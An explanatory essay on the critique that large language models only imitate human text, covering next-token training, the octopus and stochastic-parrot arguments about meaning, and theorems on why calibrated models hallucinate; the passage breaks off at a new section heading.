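# The objection that deep learning only imitates human work, and the case for hybrid systems with explicit goals

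## What the objection says and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train the models on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems.

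Critics have long made the mimicry objection, which holds that a system built this way copies the surface of human work without tracking meaning, truth, causes or goals. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, put it bluntly to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025), saying that large language models are "about mimicking people, doing what people say you should do". As a remedy, some critics propose joining the learned network to parts that a programmer writes by hand, with the goals and rules spelled out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is probably the best-known advocate of this approach.

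### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. The network takes in those five words and returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary. In a version simplified to four tokens, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the network again on the longer phrase.

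In training the text already exists, so the program can compare the prediction with what came next. The measure of error, the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token:

loss = −log p(actual next token | text so far)

If the text continues with "all", the loss (in natural logarithms) is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "the", the loss is 1.11, and with "your", 1.90. The loss is zero only when the model gives the right token a probability of 1. The training algorithm averages the loss over many positions and calculates how each of the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, affected that average. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

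The loss depends only on the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The network gets no credit for the probability it gave to "the", even though "the" would also have made a sensible sentence, and the loss does not depend on whether the sentence is true. Suppose a phrase continues with "all" in 60 cases out of 100 and with "the" in the other 40. If p is the probability the network gives to "all", the average loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.6. So the objective is imitation in a strict sense, because a network scores best when its probabilities match the habits of the people who wrote the text.

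Training also uses what Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. After each prediction, the program discards the network's guess and supplies the real text up to the next position. A bad guess changes the weights but doesn't affect which token comes next.

Reducing the loss takes a lot of knowledge, though. To predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is", a network needs some arithmetic, and to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it needs some literary history. From enough sentences that begin "The professor said that", it may also learn to assume that professors are men. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that even GPT-2-small, a tiny model by later standards, beat people who had practised the task for an hour or two, although those people could write more coherent text than GPT-2. Predicting text is a different skill from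 writing it, because a predictor has to estimate the probability of everything a stranger might have written, quirks included, instead of finding one good sentence.

### Which stages of training imitate people

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a huge body of writing. The resulting model continues documents rather than answering requests. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That was a reasonable guess about what might come next on a web page.

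Developers repair this by fine-tuning the model on examples, or instruction tuning. They collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses and train the model to predict the responses, token by token. The loss is the same as before, so the model is still learning to imitate text, though the text is more carefully chosen. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, describes this stage as "no different from pre-training" except that the dataset is much smaller and better.

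In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. One common form bases the scores on human preferences. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe it in three steps. People rank several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to get high scores from the second model. This method copies human judgement rather than human text, and the judgement isn't always good. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a preference pair about whether ketchup is a smoothie, in which the preferred answer asserts that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies".

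The other common form uses problems whose answers a program can check. For example, a problem might ask how much seed Herman needs if he feeds the birds half a cup every morning and every afternoon from December to February. A response that reaches the correct answer, 90 cups, earns the reward, whether or not any person ever reasoned that way. This matters because web text tends to leave out the reasoning. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) calls such text "passive data" and notes that a passage may give a mathematical problem and its final answer without the steps between. A model trained only to predict text has to learn from what people wrote down, while one trained on checked answers can try steps of its own, though it starts from a network that learned by imitation.

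Mueller and Gao's lecture slides, *Post-training* (2026), distinguish reinforcement learning, which learns from experience, from copying training data. That is roughly right, but reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict what somebody wrote. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) applies it to next-token prediction: the model reasons before it predicts, and it earns a reward when its prediction matches the token in the corpus. It seems more useful to look at where the model's score comes from than at whether the method is called reinforcement learning.

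### Five claims in one objection

Sutton made several complaints to Patel within a few minutes. Language models mimic people who have a model of the world, he said, without having one themselves. They can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Nothing in their set-up makes one reply right and another wrong, and they have no goals. Other critics add that the models don't grasp the words at all, which is the charge behind the phrase "stochastic parrot". Sorted out, the objection contains five claims:

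1. A language model has no access to meaning, because it trains on words and never meets the things that the words refer to.
2. It has no concern for truth, because the loss depends on what people wrote and not on whether they were correct.
3. It has no knowledge of causes, because it sees only what others recorded and never changes anything to find out what follows.
4. It has no skill beyond its source text, because a perfect score at prediction means matching the people who wrote it.
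5. It has no goals of its own, because continuing a text is not an attempt to bring anything about.

These are five separate claims, as some fairly ordinary cases show. A novelist knows what her sentences mean but doesn't care, while writing fiction, whether they are true. A pocket calculator gives correct sums without access to what anyone is counting. A program that simulates the tides can represent causes correctly without having a goal. A thermostat has a goal, in a thin sense, but doesn't represent why the heater warms the room.

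Skill is also possible without meaning. A SAT solver is a program that determines whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that such solvers handle problems with millions of variables, which no human could do. Yet a solver contains nothing about what the variables stand for. So if a language model does something that no person has done, that is strong evidence against the claim about skill but has little bearing on the claim about meaning.

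When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton allowed that a model can have a goal in mathematics, which is to find the proof. He compared this to ordinary planning and contrasted it with the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of actions. On his view, then, the claim about goals can fail in mathematics while the claim about causes stands. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he gives the models some credit, putting them at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

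Patel suggested that next-token prediction is a goal, and Sutton replied that it can't be one, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. He is right about pretraining, where teacher forcing means that each next token comes from the training text, whatever the model predicted. But his reply is much weaker once the model is trained by checking its answers, because its own output then determines the score.

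A popular argument for all five claims is that the model is just predicting the next token, so it can't be doing any of these other things. Millière and Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it doesn't follow that a piano can't produce harmony. To make the argument work, a critic would have to show that a next-token predictor can't have the ability in question. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, add that calling a model a "parrot" is different from calling it a "predictor", since a predictor might in principle use meanings, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting words.

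Grzankowski and colleagues also deny that "next-token predictor" adequately describes a finished model. They compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer reworked it for them. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but on their account it is still a water displacer because its makers never redesigned it for that use. Language models, they argue, have been redesigned, because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice. This argument is persuasive for reinforcement learning but less so for instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token objective and changes the training text. The new function may also be only to satisfy the user, which doesn't have to involve truth.

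None of this shows that the models have the abilities in question. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose builders had stored a good answer to every question a judge could ask. It would converse like an adult, but philosophers mostly agree that it wouldn't be intelligent, since it only looks things up. Millière and Buckner treat "language models are Blockheads" as a null hypothesis, to be refuted with evidence about what trained models do and what goes on inside them. They think the evidence refutes it. But neither side can settle the question by pointing to the training objective.

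### Symbolic programs, planners and hybrid systems

The proposed remedy draws on symbolic AI, an older approach in which people write the rules a program uses to manipulate symbols such as words, logical statements or positions on a board. This approach dominated the field from about 1965 until the early 1990s. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a conversational program from 1971, analysed users' sentences with a complicated set of hand-written grammatical rules. When a program like that goes wrong, a programmer can look for the faulty rule. The largest Llama 3.1 model, by contrast, has 405 billion weights, all set by training and none labelled with its function.

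The mimicry objection can also apply to programs whose rules were written by hand. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and substituting words. It learned nothing from data and was a far purer mimic than any modern language model. People still confided in it, and some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed.

So the case for symbolic parts has to rest on what particular parts do. The most important one here is the planner, a procedure that compares possible actions by their predicted results and chooses among them. A car's route finder is a simple planner that estimates the travel time of many routes and picks the fastest. It also has an explicit goal structure, meaning a goal, plan or score stored in a form that other parts of the program can read and act on. If the stored destination changes, the route changes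 too. A language model may give excellent directions, but its programmers haven't set aside a place in it that is guaranteed to hold the destination.

A hybrid system joins a learned component to a hand-written one, such as a planner, a rule engine or a checker (a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether a proposed answer is valid). Researchers usually call such systems "neurosymbolic AI", a term that still has no generally accepted formal definition, according to *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025). *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design* (2025) distinguishes unified systems, which merge neural and symbolic processing, from hybrids, which keep them in separate components. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a familiar hybrid. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) classes it as a symbolic problem solver that uses a neural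 network as a subroutine to guide its search.

Language models have become harder to distinguish from hybrid systems. Marra and colleagues observe that frontier models already rely on solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, both to answer questions and to provide training signals. Rewarding a model in training for answers that pass a checker makes valid answers more likely, but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will be valid. If the checker is also used after training, it can reject every invalid answer.

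Even then, the guarantee is only that the symbols satisfy the rules, and the learned part has to attach the right meaning to them. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Since both call for the same action, the network can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still obey every rule. The mistake becomes apparent only when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may drive through red lights.

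Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy against people, is a good test of the remedy because it joins a language model that writes the messages to a planner that chooses the moves. Its designers, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, started from a version of the mimicry objection. They wrote in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that standard training would teach their dialogue model only to imitate the messages in its data, not to outperform them.

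## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

The claim about meaning rests on an argument that the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) made before ChatGPT existed. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), held that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. Researchers have not settled the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

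### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller use "form" for any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. M contains every pair (e, i) in which someone can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding e means recovering i from it, and the listener has to do much of that work. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to start from the words' conventional meaning and guess that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

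The argument starts from the definition of meaning as a relation between form and something that isn't form. A language model trains on form alone, and data that show only one side of a relation don't contain enough information to learn the relation. By this argument, a language model can't learn meaning, and extra text doesn't help because it only adds more form.

In a well-known thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other by telegraph. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the undersea cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and poses as B. It manages small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Then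 a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for advice. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same plea for help.

The story conflates two kinds of failure. The octopus couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects, which follows from the set-up. The claim that it couldn't give useful advice about bears is a prediction about behaviour, and it depends on how little the octopus has read. The web is full of advice about bears, so a present-day chatbot would give A a sensible answer.

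Bender and Koller imagine a model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program. They take a program's meaning to be the function it computes from inputs to outputs, which they say the source code alone doesn't include. In a companion example, a model is trained on English text and photographs with nothing to connect them, then asked how many dogs in one picture are jumping. They readily admit that both tests are unfair, since their point is that the training data lack what the model would need to pass.

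They also cite studies of children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants in another experiment learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person but not from recordings. These studies are good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about a very different kind of learner that reads more text than any child could hear.

Bender and Koller's conclusion is narrower than people often suppose, because by "language model" they mean a system trained only to predict strings, such as a model fresh from pretraining. They exempt systems that also learn from data in which people have marked how pieces of text relate in meaning, such as reading-comprehension questions. Instruction tuning and training on human preferences arguably fall under that exemption.

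### The parrot passage and its authors in 2026

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, though much of the paper deals with other topics, including the bias that models absorb from web text. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They argue that the text it produces has no basis in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, and couldn't have one, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

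"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that readers find a language model's text coherent because people can't help imagining whoever wrote the words they read. The authors worried about the effects of this habit when no person wrote the text. They also warned that fluent machine translation can hide errors in conveying what a person meant. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

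In 2026, Bender told IEEE Spectrum that she had meant "stochastic parrots" only for language models that generate synthetic text, not for all AI, and not as an insult, according to AInauten's summary of *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*. This fits her view in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "AI" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. She also calls the phrase a description, not an empirical hypothesis, and grants that models trained on images and text may meet the 2020 definition of meaning in a thin sense. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, also wrote in 2026 that the phrase applies to language models and not to AI in general.

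The passage is only partly a description. Researchers can investigate whether a network's output depends on a model of the world by looking inside the network, and they have. The part about communicative intent is closer to a description, though even a sympathetic reader, the artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), has trouble with some of the wording. In a line-by-line reading on his blog, he points out that web text is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners, though he says the text doesn't capture the intent behind it. He finds the denial of any model of the reader hardest to accept, because an industry now tunes these systems to suit an imagined reader.

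Critics of the phrase "stochastic parrots" disagree about what is wrong with it. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) concedes that the phrase fit models trained only to predict the next token, but says that today's models are nothing like them. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls the critique "philosophically undead", refuted on some readings and valid on others, because nobody defined it clearly. The second diagnosis seems right, since a system can have a detailed model of the world and still have no intent to communicate.

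### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition that the octopus argument starts from. They favour conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. Their best example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so a link to particular objects can't fix the concept. People recognise a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards arrived, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

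Other terms are meaningful without having a visible referent. "Justice" refers to something we can't see, and a perpetual motion machine can't exist. On this view, the octopus knows a good deal about coconuts but not everything, such as what they look like. People who had never heard of H₂O likewise had only partial knowledge of water.

Bender and Koller had anticipated something like this. They say that intents can concern abstract things such as bank accounts, and that relations among words alone are only a kind of "deep syntax". Part of the dispute is over the word "meaning", but the substantive disagreement is about how much a learner can recover from one side of a relation. Both papers use the metaphor of a projection. For Bender and Koller, the messages on the cable are a projection of the islanders' intents, and working back from the messages is hopeless. For Piantadosi and Hill, text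 is a low-dimensional projection of how people use concepts, and a projection can preserve a lot. Physicists showed in 1980 that a one-dimensional record of a system's behaviour is sometimes enough to reconstruct its many-dimensional geometry. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, never saw a zinc ion in training, yet it often correctly places the parts of the protein that surround one.

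These analogies don't prove that text preserves enough information to learn meaning. But they do undermine the argument that, because the data show only one side, nothing about the other side can be learned. Piantadosi and Hill treat the question as empirical and cite studies of what models represent internally, such as one that found the geometry of colour space in a text-only model.

Their position also has a gap, because a network of relations can be entirely correct without determining which things in the world it is about. They partly allow for this by counting reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They also cite work in which language models needed only a few examples linking words to things to match their internal structure to the world's. If that holds generally, the octopus needs far less than a life on land, and being shown a few objects could be enough.

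### What assertions in a text can reveal

Bender and Koller considered how a learner might infer the meaning of code from unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other programs work. Unit tests contain statements such as "x = 3; assert x == 3". Programmers mostly assert things they expect to be true, so these assertions could be clues to what the code means. Ordinary language has similar statements, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

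In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalised this question. They gave an idealised learner an oracle that correctly answers whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is far more help than real text provides. The learner uses it to compute a representation of each expression. A second procedure, which sees the representations and the context but can't consult the oracle, must then correctly decide whether two expressions have the same value.

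Their first theorem covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner always succeeds in these languages. Given an expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. It represents the expression by that string's position in the order, so two expressions get the same number exactly when they are equal.

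The second theorem concerns languages in which values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small languages based on Python. Each contains a hidden constant M, which may be any whole number or infinity, and a function that returns True when a given number n is less than M. The learner must determine whether the function is equivalent to the constant True, which it is only if M is infinite. Suppose the learner has tested values of n up to 1,000 and got True every time. A language in which M is 1,001 would give the same answers to those tests but return False from 1,001 onwards. However many tests the learner runs before it stops, some finite M fits them all, so no procedure works for the whole family.

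This limit is real but easy to overstate, because the learner has to be right in infinitely many contexts and may never make a mistake. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Without a maximum, a person who could only run the same tests couldn't find M either, unless someone revealed it. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

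The positive theorem is also limited, because the learner finds out that "2+2" and "4" have the same value but not what that value is. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning consists of identifying objects in the world, an ungrounded system lacks it by definition. They asked whether such a system could at least imitate understanding, and the answer depends on the language and on how perfect the imitation must be.

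### Reference borrowed from other speakers

People can refer to things they have never encountered. They can talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him because other people used his name before them, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports the argument of Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that language models, which learn from the writing of the same community, may inherit reference in much the same way.

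Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, defend a related view. According to the summary in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they distinguish five kinds of grounding, the connection between words and what they are about, and treat reference as the central kind. They argue that causal history gives some text-only models this kind of grounding and that training on human feedback deepens it. They deliberately don't say whether the models understand anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* reasonably asks what such grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding.

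Causal history alone can't be enough for reference. A tape recording of the word "Peano" also descends from people who used the name, but the recorder doesn't refer to anyone. So a defender of the view that models refer has to explain what a model does with a word that a recorder doesn't, and any good answer will draw on the model's internal workings or its training.

If a speaker can borrow a word's reference from other speakers, then "coconut" in the octopus's messages refers to coconuts, because the word came from the islanders. The octopus still couldn't recognise a coconut on a beach. A city-dweller who says "elm" but can't tell an elm from a beech is in much the same position, and most people would say that he means elms. So it takes fairly little to refer to a thing, and a speaker can do it without being able to recognise the thing. Bender and Koller's definition requires more than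 reference or recognition, because it involves recovering what a speaker was trying to do.

### Whether good prediction requires understanding

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that a system can't predict the next word very well unless it understands what came before. Bender and Koller come close to agreeing. They write that people keep having new things to say, so an octopus without access to meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep replying convincingly. They therefore expected such systems to fail eventually, while Hinton concludes that systems that mostly reply convincingly do understand.

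Memorisation can't fully explain what language models do. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro compares the size of a model with the size of its training text. A version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text comes to somewhere between 4 and 15 terabytes, about 30 to 100 times as much. The model can memorise particular passages but can't store all of the text, so it must have found patterns that let it reconstruct text and handle new cases. As Gilestro says, this doesn't show that the model understands the text, since the file-compression program gzip exploits patterns too.

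A model may also learn the wrong patterns. BERT, an early Google language model, did suspiciously well on a test of whether it could follow arguments. When researchers added examples that negated one part of each original, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer, its score fell to chance. Bender and Koller cite this among their reasons for caution, and it is a fair warning against the simple form of Hinton's inference. Training lowers a model's average error over an enormous variety of text, so a model can predict very well overall and still rely on shallow cues for a particular subject. Good prediction is evidence of understanding, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether shallow cues have been ruled out, which has to be checked for each subject.

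### Objections that no evidence could answer

Gilestro's main complaint is about method. He describes a "mimicry trap" with three parts: a prior conviction that a certain kind of being can't have some ability, behaviour that would be evidence of that ability in anyone else, and a habit of calling that behaviour imitation to preserve the conviction. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who published accomplished poetry in 1773. Eighteen prominent citizens attested that she had written it, but only after examining her. Thomas Jefferson later conceded that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but denied that it could produce a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the structure of the reasoning, not the wrongs.

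He asks sceptics to specify in advance what would change their minds, using a measurable criterion that counts equally when a person or an animal meets it. He thinks the philosopher Luciano Floridi fails this test. Floridi defines intelligence as requiring work with meanings and describes language models as working only on formal structure, so nothing a model does could change his conclusion that it lacks intelligence.

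Bender and Koller do better than that, because they made predictions. They said that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and they named a result that would seem to contradict them: accurate translation by a system that had learned each language separately, without translated examples. But in the next sentence they said they would conclude from such a result that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This is very close to the pattern Gilestro describes. Anyone can define understanding as the recovery of communicative intent and keep that definition whatever machines do, but the definition then gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at anything in particular. The same is true of the parrot phrase if, as Bender says, it isn't an empirical hypothesis.

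The comparison with Wheatley also has limits. There was never a serious reason to think her poems came from anything but the abilities that produce poems in other people. There is a serious reason for such doubt about a language model, because its training rewards matching what people wrote, and Gilestro accepts that how a system was built is real evidence about it. He also considers doubts about grounding legitimate. His strongest claims concern finished systems with tools and memory, and he makes very few about models that have only been pretrained, the kind Bender and Koller wrote about.

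### What images and running code add

Bender and Koller's argument assumes that the training data contain only form, which is not true when a model is trained on images together with text. They acknowledge that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text with grounding data attached, to the extent that the data represent what the speaker intended. Their photograph test was impossible because nothing connected the pictures to the words. Captions provide that connection, so a model trained on captioned pictures can pick out the coconut. This result is consistent with their definition of meaning and their claim that a relation can't be learned from one side alone, because the model has data from both sides.

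Running code does the same for the Java example, perhaps more completely. If a model writes programs in training, and a computer runs them and scores the results, the training signal depends on what the programs do with their inputs, which is what Bender and Koller say a Java program means.

Live data are a more disputed case. Salvaggio considers a chatbot that checks a railway's data to find out whether a train has left. He thinks this makes little difference to meaning, because the train's position reaches the model as more text. But a camera also provides only a signal, and the important question is whether the signal changes when the train moves. A live feed does change, unlike a web page written years ago.

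Some defenders of text-only models argue that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts, and they cite Deafblind people such as Helen Keller. Bender (2026), in lecture slides, traces the comparison to a 2021 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and reports seeing it again in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. She objects that it dehumanises Deafblind people. The argument is also weak, because Keller learned words from a teacher who spelled them into her hand, and she could touch the things they named. Her case shows that a learner can do without sight and hearing, but not that one can do without any contact with the world.

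Pictures help much less with communicative intent. A photograph of a closed window doesn't show that somebody wants it open, which is presumably why Bender says image-and-text models have meaning only in a thin sense. Piantadosi and Hill, who are far more generous to them, wrote in 2022 that even models trained on images lacked knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words. Human feedback probably helps more, since raters judge whether a reply gave them what they wanted. Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggested a stricter test for telling real communicative intent from text that someone has merely steered towards a topic. They would ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces, and no training data can supply that accountability.

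## Whether a predictor of likely text can track truth

According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that "you might as well be asking a Magic 8 ball". The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a related charge in their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". They took the word from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for the talk of people who don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who have to keep the truth in mind to hide it.

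Experiments can test Bender's claim, because it implies that a model's accuracy should look like luck. The charge of indifference is less clear, since it could apply to the training objective or to the finished model.

Both charges start from the fact that language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

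### Why accurate text still produces false statements

Web text contains many mistakes, and a model that learns to predict it will repeat some of them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites the example of TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models reproduce familiar human misconceptions. But Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor will make things up even if every sentence in its training text is true.

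Their example is a sentence about someone named Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because of the good reviews. The web is full of sentences like this, so a model that matches the web's statistics has to give them a fair amount of probability. A program that generates text from the model will produce more of them, with different names and details, and nearly all will be false. The same probabilities are useful in a phone keyboard, which can suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". They cause trouble only when someone reads the output as a factual report.

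The theorem applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole pieces of information rather than single tokens. A calibrated model gives sandwich reports as a group, including those absent from its training text, about as much probability as they have in real text.

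How much the model invents therefore depends on how many facts the training text left out. Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share from the items that appear exactly once. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. If nearly every species had appeared many times, she could be confident that few were missing.

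The same reasoning works for birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of new birthday statements would concern people whose birthday the text never gave. The model can only guess those dates, and about one guess in 365 will be right. Kalai and Vempala would therefore expect errors on roughly 20% of the birthdays it states. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their share of the text indicates how many others are missing.

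Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With 99% probability, in their idealised setting:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, w is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. For birthdays, s is 0.2 and w is 364. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, because the correction for sample size is much larger. The often-quoted figure of "at least 20%" is a fair approximation for very large training sets.

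The theorem applies only when the facts are arbitrary. According to *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis, this means that, given the training data, no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the average unseen statement. Birthdays roughly satisfy this condition, but many facts don't. A model can determine that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen those two numbers together, because it can learn the rule. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors about Einstein's birthday, which appears all over the web.

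It also does little to explain invented references, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published article usually appears in many places, including the author's own CV. Yet models do invent references. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title, and note that consulting a database while generating text would help even if the database contained only the training data.

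### Generating statements and judging them

The birthday result is a special case of a more general bound, which connects a model's errors in writing to its errors in telling valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be entirely correct. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. They turn the language model into a judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then:

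generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake. When the judge accepts a falsehood, the model must have given it a probability above 1/|E|, and it generates the falsehood with that probability. When the judge rejects a valid statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. But a calibrated model must still give about the right total probability to everything below the threshold. The valid statements there account for little of that total, because they are few and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the quiz.

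Suppose the quiz consists of birthdays missing from the training text. The text gives the model no basis for favoring one date over another, so the judge treats true and false dates alike and gets half the quiz wrong. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, so the model should be wrong almost every time it states such a birthday, as expected when guessing among 365 dates.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce its loss, so training tends to make that adjustment. This argument applies to any system that fits the overall distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time.

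A high judging error can also come from a poor model rather than missing facts. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "his mind" or "her mind", because the pronoun that settles it came earlier. If both cases are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 similarly failed when Kalai and colleagues asked it how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, probably in part because it processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. Better reasoning fixed this error, but it can't supply missing facts such as a stranger's birthday.

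Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly. Their bound implies that any language model that makes no errors of this kind must be badly calibrated. This partly supports the critics, because it means that imitating accurate writers, even perfectly accurate ones, isn't enough to make a system accurate. To stop inventing birthdays, a model has to depart from the statistics of the text it learned from.

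### How right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

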